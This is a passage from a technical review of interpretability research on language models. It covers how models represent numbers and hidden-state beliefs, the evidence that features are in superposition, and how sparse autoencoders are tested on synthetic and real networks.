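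They tested whether the models use this shape by giving them a sum, such as 52 + 31, and replacing the activation vector for 52 with the helix's approximation of the vector for another number, such as 27. They then measured how much this raised the score for 58, the answer to 27 + 31. For comparison, they also used the real activation vector for 27, a version that kept only its nine main PCA components, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table gives GPT-J's largest increase in any layer.

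| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect and did better than PCA with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the vector hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. This is good evidence that the models use the helix to add. But the helix doesn't capture everything, since it had just 68% of the real vector's effect in the last task, where the model only has to repeat the number.

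The rest of the algorithm is less certain. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the position where the model answers. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. When they replaced the real inputs with these waves and set all other neurons to their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

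Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that step, so we can't tell from their evidence whether the models use the Clock, the Pizza, or neither. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

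Llama doesn't use the toy networks' method even when it counts months, which is a modular task. Feucht and colleagues found that it first does ordinary addition, whereas the toy network would have moved around a circle of twelve positions.

Models may also differ in how they perform the same task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to check whether two networks work alike without first explaining either of them. The method changes parts of each network that don't affect the task, then tests whether a network's activation vectors resemble those of its own altered versions more than those of the other network. On a task in which models complete a sentence with the right name, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A mechanism found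 in a small model may therefore be a good guide to a larger model of the same family but not to models of other families.

### Rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. Each heuristic is a simple rule implemented by one neuron. For example, one neuron raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to a particular pattern of digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes another neuron, which responds when the result is divisible by 5.

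Such a rule is compatible with waves, because a single wave can produce it. Suppose a neuron receives cos(72° × n) − 0.31, where n is the result, and applies a ReLU. If n is a multiple of 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.69. For any other n, the cosine is at most 0.309, so the neuron outputs zero. Someone studying this neuron would find a wave with period 5 in its input and a rule about divisibility by 5 in its output. Applying a threshold to a wave with a long period similarly gives a rule about a range of results.

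The two accounts differ on whether the neurons implement one coherent method. If they all depend on the same helix, changing the helix should change them together in a predictable way. A bag of heuristics could include rules unrelated to the helix, such as rules for particular pairs of numbers. The wave-based inputs preserved three quarters of GPT-J's performance with the selected neurons, which suggests that such rules aren't the main method there, though they may still contribute.

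*Modular Arithmetic* found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and confirmed with interventions that each affects its own digit. This can also be described in terms of waves, since the units digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two digits every 100. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced addition with a different method. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), they found one pathway for the approximate size of the result and another for the precise part. This closely resembles the split between long and short waves in GPT-2-XL.

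Later work also supports the existence of the code. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a study by Štefánik and colleagues that found that different model families share wave-like representations of numbers, and that models are more accurate when their representation of the answer is closer to a perfect wave. The link with accuracy is only a correlation, but the study extends the finding well beyond the first few models.

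Modular addition has therefore been a useful guide to how language models represent numbers, but a much less reliable guide to how they compute with them. Researchers have replaced number vectors with helices and filtered out their periodic components, and both interventions had the expected effects. No one has yet done a comparable intervention on the step that combines two numbers.

### Predicting a hidden state

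The second task comes with a much more detailed prediction. A machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. It then prints a letter, which matches its state with probability 0.8 and is each of the other two with probability 0.1. This is a hidden Markov process, because the next state depends only on the current one and we see only the letters.

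The best way to predict the next letter is to track the probability of each of the three states. These probabilities are the belief state. Before the first letter, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the machine prints "a", the belief becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The machine may change state before the next letter, so the belief then becomes (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). If the machine then prints "b", we multiply by the chance of a "b" in each state, which gives (0.066, 0.136, 0.017), and divide by the total to get (0.30, 0.62, 0.08). If the machine instead prints "b" and then "a", the belief is (0.62, 0.30, 0.08).

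Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle (a simplex) whose corners each represent certainty about one state. After an "a", the probability of state A is at least 0.47, whatever came before, so the belief must lie in a smaller triangle near A's corner. The same is true for "b" and "c". These three triangles touch only at their corners, which leaves a gap in the middle. Each contains three smaller triangles, one for each possible previous letter, and so on without end. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, which we can calculate before training any network.

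Shai and colleagues looked for such a fractal in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained transformers to predict the letters of a similar process, called Mess3, and recorded the activation vectors after the last layer. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of a vector's numbers that come closest to the correct beliefs. When they plotted these sums for all the inputs, the points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was better when the network's loss was lower.

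This is a more demanding test than finding a circle, because the prediction specifies the whole arrangement and there would be no other reason to expect a fractal. But regression can select the plane that best fits the prediction from a high-dimensional space. The belief also depends mostly on the last few letters, so a network that stored only those letters could produce a rough version of the picture. An untrained network is therefore an important baseline, as it was for reading ANDs from random layers.

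The network's output could also account for part of the match. In the example above, the probability that the next letter is "a" equals 0.17 plus 0.49 times the current probability of state A. Any network that predicts the letters perfectly must therefore output probabilities that form a scaled copy of the same fractal. A clearer test would use a process in which two beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later letters. Shai and colleagues report that the beliefs they recovered contained information about letters beyond the next one, which the training objective doesn't directly reward.

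### Beliefs in language models

This test is hard to repeat on a language model because nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the shape to look for. The closest attempt so far, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), added a known process to the text. A teacher model wrote the text while its activation vectors were pushed along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. A hidden process with eight states, arranged in a ring, determined the direction at each moment. The paper then trained a student model on this text and used regression to read the belief about the current state from the student's activation vectors.

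The student tracked the belief, though less precisely than an ideal observer with access to the teacher. One control had never seen the altered text. Its activation vectors predicted the belief poorly, though they still identified the current state more often than chance. A second control had seen all eight states as often as the student had, but had not learned which state tends to follow which. The student's R² was only about 0.08 higher than this control's.

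Only that small difference concerns the ring. After enough words in one state, any model that can recognise the state will be nearly certain of it, whether or not it knows the order of the states. So the experiment shows that a language model can pick up a hidden variable from natural-looking text, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model learns the predicted geometry. Even a larger difference would have come from a process that researchers had built into the text.

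*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied existing language models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families as they read long series of numbers. Their activation vectors formed similar curved shapes in all three families, and these shapes were more finely resolved in deeper layers. But when the source of the numbers changed, the studied model settled on new predictions much faster than an ideal Bayesian observer would under standard assumptions. Language models may therefore represent something like beliefs in an orderly way without following the rule Shai and colleagues used to calculate their fractal. If so, a researcher who relied on that rule would predict the wrong shape, even if they knew the process that generated the text.

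Most of this evidence comes from decoding beliefs from activation vectors, so it doesn't establish that the network's predictions depend on those beliefs. The student model would be a good place to test whether they do, since its hidden process is known. Researchers could move its activation vector from the point for one belief to the point for another and check whether its predictions, both for the next word and for later ones, change by the amount the hidden process implies.

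## Which predictions of superposition have been checked in large networks?

Researchers can predict the fractal of beliefs only if they know the process that generated the data. Superposition is easier to test in this respect. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, this should affect how its loss depends on its width, which small changes to an input cause it to make mistakes, and which combinations of ideas it handles badly. Researchers can measure all three effects without a complete list of the network's features.

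### More features than dimensions

The most basic prediction is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for examples in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose compound words such as "social security", which the model receives as two tokens that mean something different together. These features should suit superposition well because there are far more such pairs than neurons, and two of them are never active at the same position, since only one pair can end at any given token.

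In "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", Gurnee et al. trained probes that could use only a few neurons to detect 21 compound words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from pairs that shared just one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many different unrelated strings. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

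In the billion-parameter model, adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. This can work because few other word pairs activate all three neurons. For example, if each neuron responded to 1% of other word pairs, independently of the other two, only one pair in a million would activate all three.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Any number of features can fit into two dimensions if only one is active at a time. For example, 100 features can be spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. The projection onto a feature's direction is then 1 when that feature is active and 0.998 when its neighbour is. To tell them apart, a neuron can multiply the projection by about 507 and subtract about 506, which gives 1 for its own feature and zero or less for all the others. Large input weights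 with large negative biases are therefore a sign of tightly packed features. In all seven models, this sign was much stronger in the early layers, roughly the first quarter, than in later ones.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. Toy networks also have some neurons that respond to one thing and others that respond to several, and Elhage and colleagues had expected the same of real networks. But a neuron that seems to respond only to French may also respond to something too rare to show up in the sample.

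This is good evidence that features share neurons, but it doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons. Twenty-one compound words are far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so their directions could all be perpendicular to one another without aligning with individual neurons. A feature that takes several neurons to detect also need not be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for each of the three properties. This is less of a concern for the compound words, because their neurons also responded to unrelated strings.

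### Loss that falls as one over the width

If we treat each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature, we can count the features at the model's output. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its last activation vector with a direction for that token. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so most of the token directions must overlap with others.

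Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out how this overlap should affect the loss. They trained the toy model of superposition with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and varied its width m, the number of dimensions. They used weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

With ordinary weight decay, a network of width m stored roughly the m most common features and dropped the rest. The loss came from the dropped features, so it depended on how common they were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls as 1/m^0.2, and doubling the width lowers it by only 13%.

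Liu and colleagues then reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every direction towards length 1. The network stored all the features, and the loss came from interference. For a wide range of frequency distributions, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width.

The 1/m scaling follows from geometry. In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlaps between a feature direction of length 1 and any m perpendicular axes add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem, so they average 1/m. If the other feature directions are isotropic, meaning they favour no part of the space, their squared overlaps with this direction also average about 1/m. The error from interference grows with the squared overlap, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/m. The rule fails if a few features are far more common than the rest. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional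 to 1/i², the loss falls roughly as 1/m².

In real text, the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i, so the toy model predicts a loss that falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the losses with a term proportional to 1/m^a plus a constant for the uncertainty that no model can remove. The best value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

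The models could easily have failed this test. If they had stored only the most frequent tokens, the same theory would have predicted an exponent near 0. But superposition isn't the only possible reason for an exponent near 1:

- The wider models were also deeper, so some of the improvement may come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, which would make the two effects impossible to separate in these models.
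- An earlier toy model gives the same exponent without superposition. If m parts of a network estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.
- The constant differs between model families and datasets, and its value affects the fitted exponent.

Isotropy is also doubtful for at least one of these models. Luisto found an average overlap of 0.27 between the word vectors of the smallest GPT-2, which uses the same vectors at its output. The average squared overlap must then be at least 0.07, more than fifty times 1/768. Much of this overlap may be harmless. A component shared by all token directions would raise every score by the same amount, leaving the probabilities unchanged. Only the overlap that remains after removing this component can cause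 the loss that Liu and colleagues want to explain.

Even if their explanation is right, it covers only the output layer, with tokens as the features. It doesn't establish how many features the intermediate layers store. Training models that differ in width but not depth would at least separate the first alternative explanation from superposition.

### The overlap that random directions have

Liu and colleagues also measured the overlaps between token directions and found that the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as predicted. This is much weaker evidence than the exponent of the loss, because random directions would give the same result.

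*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examines this problem for any linear readout of n features from m dimensions. The readout is scaled so that each feature gives a reading of 1 when it alone is active with value 1. Whatever the directions, the average squared interference between two features is then at least

(n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

This is the square of the classical lower limit on the largest overlap. When n is much larger than m, it is close to 1/m.

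The proof is short if the readout uses the features' own directions. We write the overlaps between all pairs of features in an n × n table, which has 1s on its diagonal. Because everything passes through m dimensions, at most m of the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) are nonzero. The eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the diagonal, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's squared entries. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the bound.

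Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum interference at every size tested, so interference close to the minimum doesn't show that a network has found an efficient arrangement. The paper also compared interference under the best linear readout for 40 released matrices, most of them dictionaries from sparse autoencoders, and for small networks trained to compute in superposition.

| Source of the directions | Interference divided by the minimum |
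|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| Released matrices from trained language models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Small networks trained on the fourth power of the error | about 1.0002 |
| Small networks trained on squared error | 18.6 to 32.3 |

The trained language models are therefore further from the minimum than random directions are. The ratio measures how unevenly the features share the available dimensions. Under the best linear readout, each feature gets a share h of a dimension, and the shares add up to m. The total squared interference in a feature's reading is 1/h − 1. If four features share two dimensions equally, each has h = 0.5, and the interference totals 4. If two of them have h = 0.8 and the other two have h = 0.2, it totals 8.5, because the features with small shares become very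 hard to read. This also explains the last row of the table, since small networks trained on squared error tend to drop half their features, and a dropped feature has a share close to zero.

The most useful control is the set of autoencoders trained on a model with random weights. They used the same training recipe as those for the trained version of the same model, but their interference stayed near the minimum in all ten layers compared. This suggests that the extra interference comes from what the language model learned rather than from how autoencoders work. But the two ranges overlap slightly, so a ratio of 1.006 for a single dictionary means little without its own control.

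We therefore can't tell from average overlap whether training arranged the features; we have to look at which features overlap. Random directions would not put related features in clusters or the months in a circle. Nor would they let us predict which features a network will confuse, which is the basis of the next two tests.

### Small changes that fool a network

In the original toy model, interference between features gave an attacker extra ways to change a feature's reading. Suppose the attacker can change the input by a vector of length 0.1. If a feature is perpendicular to all the others, the attacker can shift its reading by at most 0.1. If it overlaps by 0.1 with each of 300 other features, the attacker can shift its reading by 0.2 by changing all of them slightly, each in the direction that adds to the error. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than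 tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Stevinson and colleagues studied attacks on small linear networks that had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. All 1,000 attempts failed when the network had a dimension for every class, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer.

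The theory also predicts that the best attack for moving the answer from class A to class B changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and B's direction minus A's. The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity with this prediction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the attack method follows the gradient, which in a linear network already points close to the predicted direction.

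The results on transfer are more informative. An attack designed for one network often fools another. Superposition would explain this if networks trained on similar data arranged their features in similar ways. When the inputs were independent, networks with different seeds had different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur together in a cyclic pattern, as months do, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

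Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images from four sets of small photographs, and reduced the number of dimensions in the activation vector just before the output. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car should also change the scores for ships and horses, by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap with those for trucks and cars. The correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of changes across the other classes was 0.89 with ten classes in two dimensions, and 0.16 with ten classes in ten dimensions. With 100 classes, it was 0.61 in 20 dimensions and 0.34 in 100.

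Some of this correlation comes from the set-up. In two dimensions, an activation vector has few ways to get from "truck" to "car", so any successful attack must move the other scores in much the same way. The narrow layer was also far from normal, since it reduced the network's accuracy from 89% to 59%. In a more realistic version without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the activation vectors effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

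These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't establish that it causes most of the vulnerability in ordinary networks, and Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it does. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and several other explanations for such weaknesses are well supported.

### Does robust training remove superposition?

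If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found this reduction in their toy model when they trained it on attacked inputs (adversarial training). But removing superposition completely required attacks 80% as large as the input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed with stronger attacks that adversarial training lowers the number of features per dimension in the toy model. They also found that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. It dipped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

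They then studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, in versions trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute, assuming that tightly packed features are harder to reconstruct. With the same number of active dictionary directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. In the last stage of the network, attacked images activated 351 dictionary directions on average, compared with 126 for clean images. A weaker, one-step attack barely raised the number.

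Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but a plausible one is that these networks may ignore fine detail in images. Their activation vectors would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct with or without superposition. Comparing the autoencoder's advantage with that of PCA would help separate the two explanations. Even without this problem, the experiment would show only that robust training changes superposition. To show that superposition causes vulnerability in ResNet18, researchers would have to change the superposition and measure the effect on attacks, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

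Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a different measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculated each dictionary direction's share of the autoencoder's total activity, then used these shares to calculate an effective number of features, e^H, where H is the entropy of the shares. Four directions count as 4 features if their shares are equal, but as about 2.6 if one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

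They applied it to image classifiers of many sizes. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, but often reduced the number on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. So the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition is wrong, at least by this measure.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gorton and Lewis used networks that sort images into 1,000 classes, a hard task for which the pattern Bereska and colleagues found also predicts a loss of features. The measure also counts features whether or not they interfere. A wide network on an easy task may have enough spare dimensions to add features that barely overlap, and so could become more robust while representing more features. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much the added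 features overlap as well as count them.

### Combinations that language models get wrong

Interference should sometimes cause errors on ordinary inputs too, not just on inputs an attacker has chosen to make it as harmful as possible. If two features have overlapping directions, a network should make more mistakes when it needs both at once. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would get wrong before testing it on them.

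For each concept in a combination, they summed the absolute values of its overlaps with the other concepts and divided by the number of concepts. The largest result was the combination's interference score. They first trained small transformers on commands built from parts such as "jump", "left" and "twice", withholding some of the possible commands. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the highest scores. This held for different model sizes and for both small and large shares of the possible commands in training.

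The researchers found the same relationship in large language models, for questions that require two steps of reasoning and for facts in different languages. To predict whether a model could complete "la capital de España es", they took a direction for the fact from the English version of the sentence, and several directions for Spanish from a variety of Spanish texts. The closer the fact's direction was to perpendicular to the Spanish directions, the more likely the model was to get the fact right.

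This is one of the better tests of interference in language models because it predicts which combinations will fail. Random directions of the same number and length would not predict this. The raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation vector for each type. They also used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure.

The main doubt is whether the angle between two features' directions causes the errors. Language models, like the original toy model, may give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. They will also have had more practice at combining those features, so the angle could predict the errors without causing them. Researchers could settle this by rotating one concept's direction away from the other, adjusting the weights that read it to match, and checking whether the errors disappear.

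### Error correction between layers

Hänni and colleagues constructed deep circuits that include layers to correct the errors caused by interference. If language models do something similar, their response to a disturbance should depend on its direction as well as its size.

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and later layers filter out any reading below 0.3. A push of length 2 in a random direction changes a typical feature's reading by about 2/√768, or 0.07, so later layers remove nearly all of the change. A push of length 0.5 along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 0.5, which is above the threshold. The long random push should therefore affect the output less than the short push along a feature. As the push along a feature grows, the output should barely change at first and then change quickly.

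In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this kind of correction by perturbing the activation vectors of language models, and reported evidence that it is specific to features. This specificity matters because a network can tolerate random disturbances for other reasons. For example, most directions may have little effect on its output.

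Finding error correction in a network would make deep computation in superposition more plausible, but it can't show that the network has more features than dimensions, because a network with perpendicular features would also benefit from ignoring small errors, whatever their source. The evidence would be stronger if the correction were greatest for the pairs of features that interfere most.

### Mixture-of-experts models

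Elhage and colleagues also suggested, but didn't test, that superposition might help explain why mixture-of-experts models perform well. A layer in such a model has several separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. We can use Elhage and colleagues' toy model to work out what to expect.

Suppose a layer has to represent 1,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens. A router divides the tokens by topic among ten experts, so that each expert handles a tenth of the tokens and has to represent only 100 of the features. Within an expert, each of these features is active on 10% of tokens. The expert therefore has fewer features to represent, and they are less sparse, both of which reduce superposition in the toy model.

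The prediction depends on how the router works, because if it sent tokens to experts at random, each expert would have to represent all 1,000 features at their original sparsity with fewer neurons. The prediction also applies only to the neurons inside the experts. All the experts read from and add to the same activation vector between layers, and that vector could have as much superposition as in an ordinary model.

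A direct test would compare a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary model trained on the same text to a similar loss. Researchers could use the compound words, which are features they know in advance, to check whether an expert's neurons respond to fewer unrelated strings than the ordinary model's neurons do. They should also compare experts with random groups of the same number of neurons from the ordinary model, because any small group will respond to fewer strings than a whole layer does.

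## Can methods validated on toy models be trusted on real ones?

Compound words make good test cases because researchers know those features in advance. They have no list of most of the other features a language model represents, so they train sparse autoencoders to produce one. The method assumes, as the toy model of superposition does, that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, which contains more directions than the vector has dimensions. Researchers first showed that the method works on synthetic data that fit this assumption, but it is harder to tell whether it works on language models.

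### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers collect a large number of activation vectors from one layer and train a small separate network on them. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc),

where z contains a strength for every direction in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. It can be a ReLU, or a TopK rule that keeps only the k largest strengths. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

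â = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty with an adjustable weight λ, favours small strengths. TopK autoencoders don't need this penalty. In one typical set-up for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary has 73,728 directions for vectors of 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoder uses about 160 directions at a time.

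Using the penalty assumes that the correct interpretation of an activation vector is the one whose strengths have the smallest sum. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. The activation vector (0.6, 0.8) could then mean cooking with strength 1, or French with strength 0.6 and dogs with strength 0.8. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for cooking. If the text was French and about a dog, the autoencoder wrongly represents it as cooking.

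An autoencoder also returns a dictionary of directions whether or not the network represents separate features that way. As with feature splitting, it can divide one continuous quantity, such as the time of day, into as many sensibly labelled directions as its dictionary allows. Treating those directions as evidence of separate features would be circular, so the method needs tests it could fail.

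### Tests with known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran the first such test in 2022. They generated random feature directions, activated a few at a time and trained autoencoders on the sums. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). To measure recovery, they took each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any dictionary direction, then averaged these values. Recovery was almost perfect with enough dictionary directions and a suitable λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, but worse when λ was too high or too low. The true directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers can't calculate this average there or use it to choose λ.

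A smaller toy model shows how the penalty can lead autoencoders to learn the wrong features. Every input combines one of two colours with one of two shapes, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. A toy network stores the colours at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the shapes at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Autoencoders trained on its activation vectors almost always learned the diagonal directions, which represent combinations such as "red circle", instead of the individual colours and shapes.

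The diagonals have the lower loss because both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, but the diagonals do so with a smaller total strength on average. If red has strength a and circle has strength b, the activation vector is (a, b). With the true directions, the strengths add up to a + b, which averages 1. With the diagonals, they add up to √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94.

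The toy example is extreme because no colour appears without a shape. When only one feature is active, representing it takes a strength of a with the true directions and √2 × a with the diagonals. By this calculation, the true directions have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. An autoencoder therefore has a better chance of separating two features if they often appear apart in its data. This is a reason to doubt its results for properties that nearly always occur together in text.

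### Larger synthetic tests

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on activation vectors built from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of exactly 3,200 directions. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variation in the activation vectors but found almost none of the features. One of the three matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

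These results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues add that a more realistic test would only be harder, but this is doubtful because their space is unusually crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 give an absent feature a false reading of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. Among 3,200 features, we would expect about 40 absent ones to have readings above 1, twice the number of active features. For 160 active features out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives about five such readings. Real activation vectors probably have less of this interference, though they may have other complications.

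In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, some are much rarer than others, and many belong to a hierarchy in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the dictionaries only 4,096 directions because they assume that a language model has more features than any dictionary can hold.

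An F1 score measured how well each dictionary direction detects its best-matching feature. The score is 1 if the direction is active exactly when the feature is. The best design reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the right answers reached 0.97, so the activation vectors contained enough information to do better.

One design chooses its directions one at a time and subtracts each from the vector before choosing the next. It reconstructed the vectors best, so anyone choosing between designs by reconstruction error would have picked it, but it was poor at finding the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, its reconstruction improved but it matched the true features less well, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors.

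Because the features of a toy model are known, researchers can also use it to test the scores they use on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several of these scores on 35 autoencoders and on a perfect one built by hand from the true features. A score for removing spurious correlations ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35. Another score measures whether removing a few directions damages one concept and spares related ones. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with dictionary quality. Sparse probing, which tries to detect a concept from a few dictionary directions, had correlations of up to 0.87.

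### Is failure in a toy a better guide than success?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark is a lower bound. An autoencoder that fails when activation vectors really are sums of fixed directions has "little hope on real LLMs", but one that succeeds may still fail on a language model whose activation vectors have some other structure.

The argument is sound if the toy is easier than the real network in every way that matters. The colours-and-shapes toy doesn't meet this condition. It contained a pairing that made the task harder, so autoencoders failed on it but succeeded in the larger test by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. The 100-dimensional test may not meet the condition either.

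There is more reason to trust SynthSAEBench. The probes show that a good method could have done well, although they were trained on the right answers and autoencoders aren't. The ranking of the autoencoder designs stayed much the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, hierarchy and frequencies of the features. The benchmark also reproduces several findings from language models. In both settings, for example, Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the vector from smaller parts of their dictionary, find features better than their reconstruction error suggests.

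Conclusions about a method drawn from synthetic data can be fragile. Chanin found that the correlation between the spurious-correlation score and the true quality of the dictionary ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the same synthetic model. A method's failure on one toy model is therefore weak evidence against it, but the evidence becomes strong if the failure persists as the toy model changes and another method succeeds on the same data.

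Success on a toy model is a weaker guide to how a method will perform on a real one than failure is. TopK recovered nearly all the features in the easier toy test by Korznikov and colleagues, but when they trained it on Gemma-2-2B, it had no clear advantage over versions with random components.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Researchers can also apply the method to an untrained network. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described what each dictionary direction responded to, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the direction would be active.

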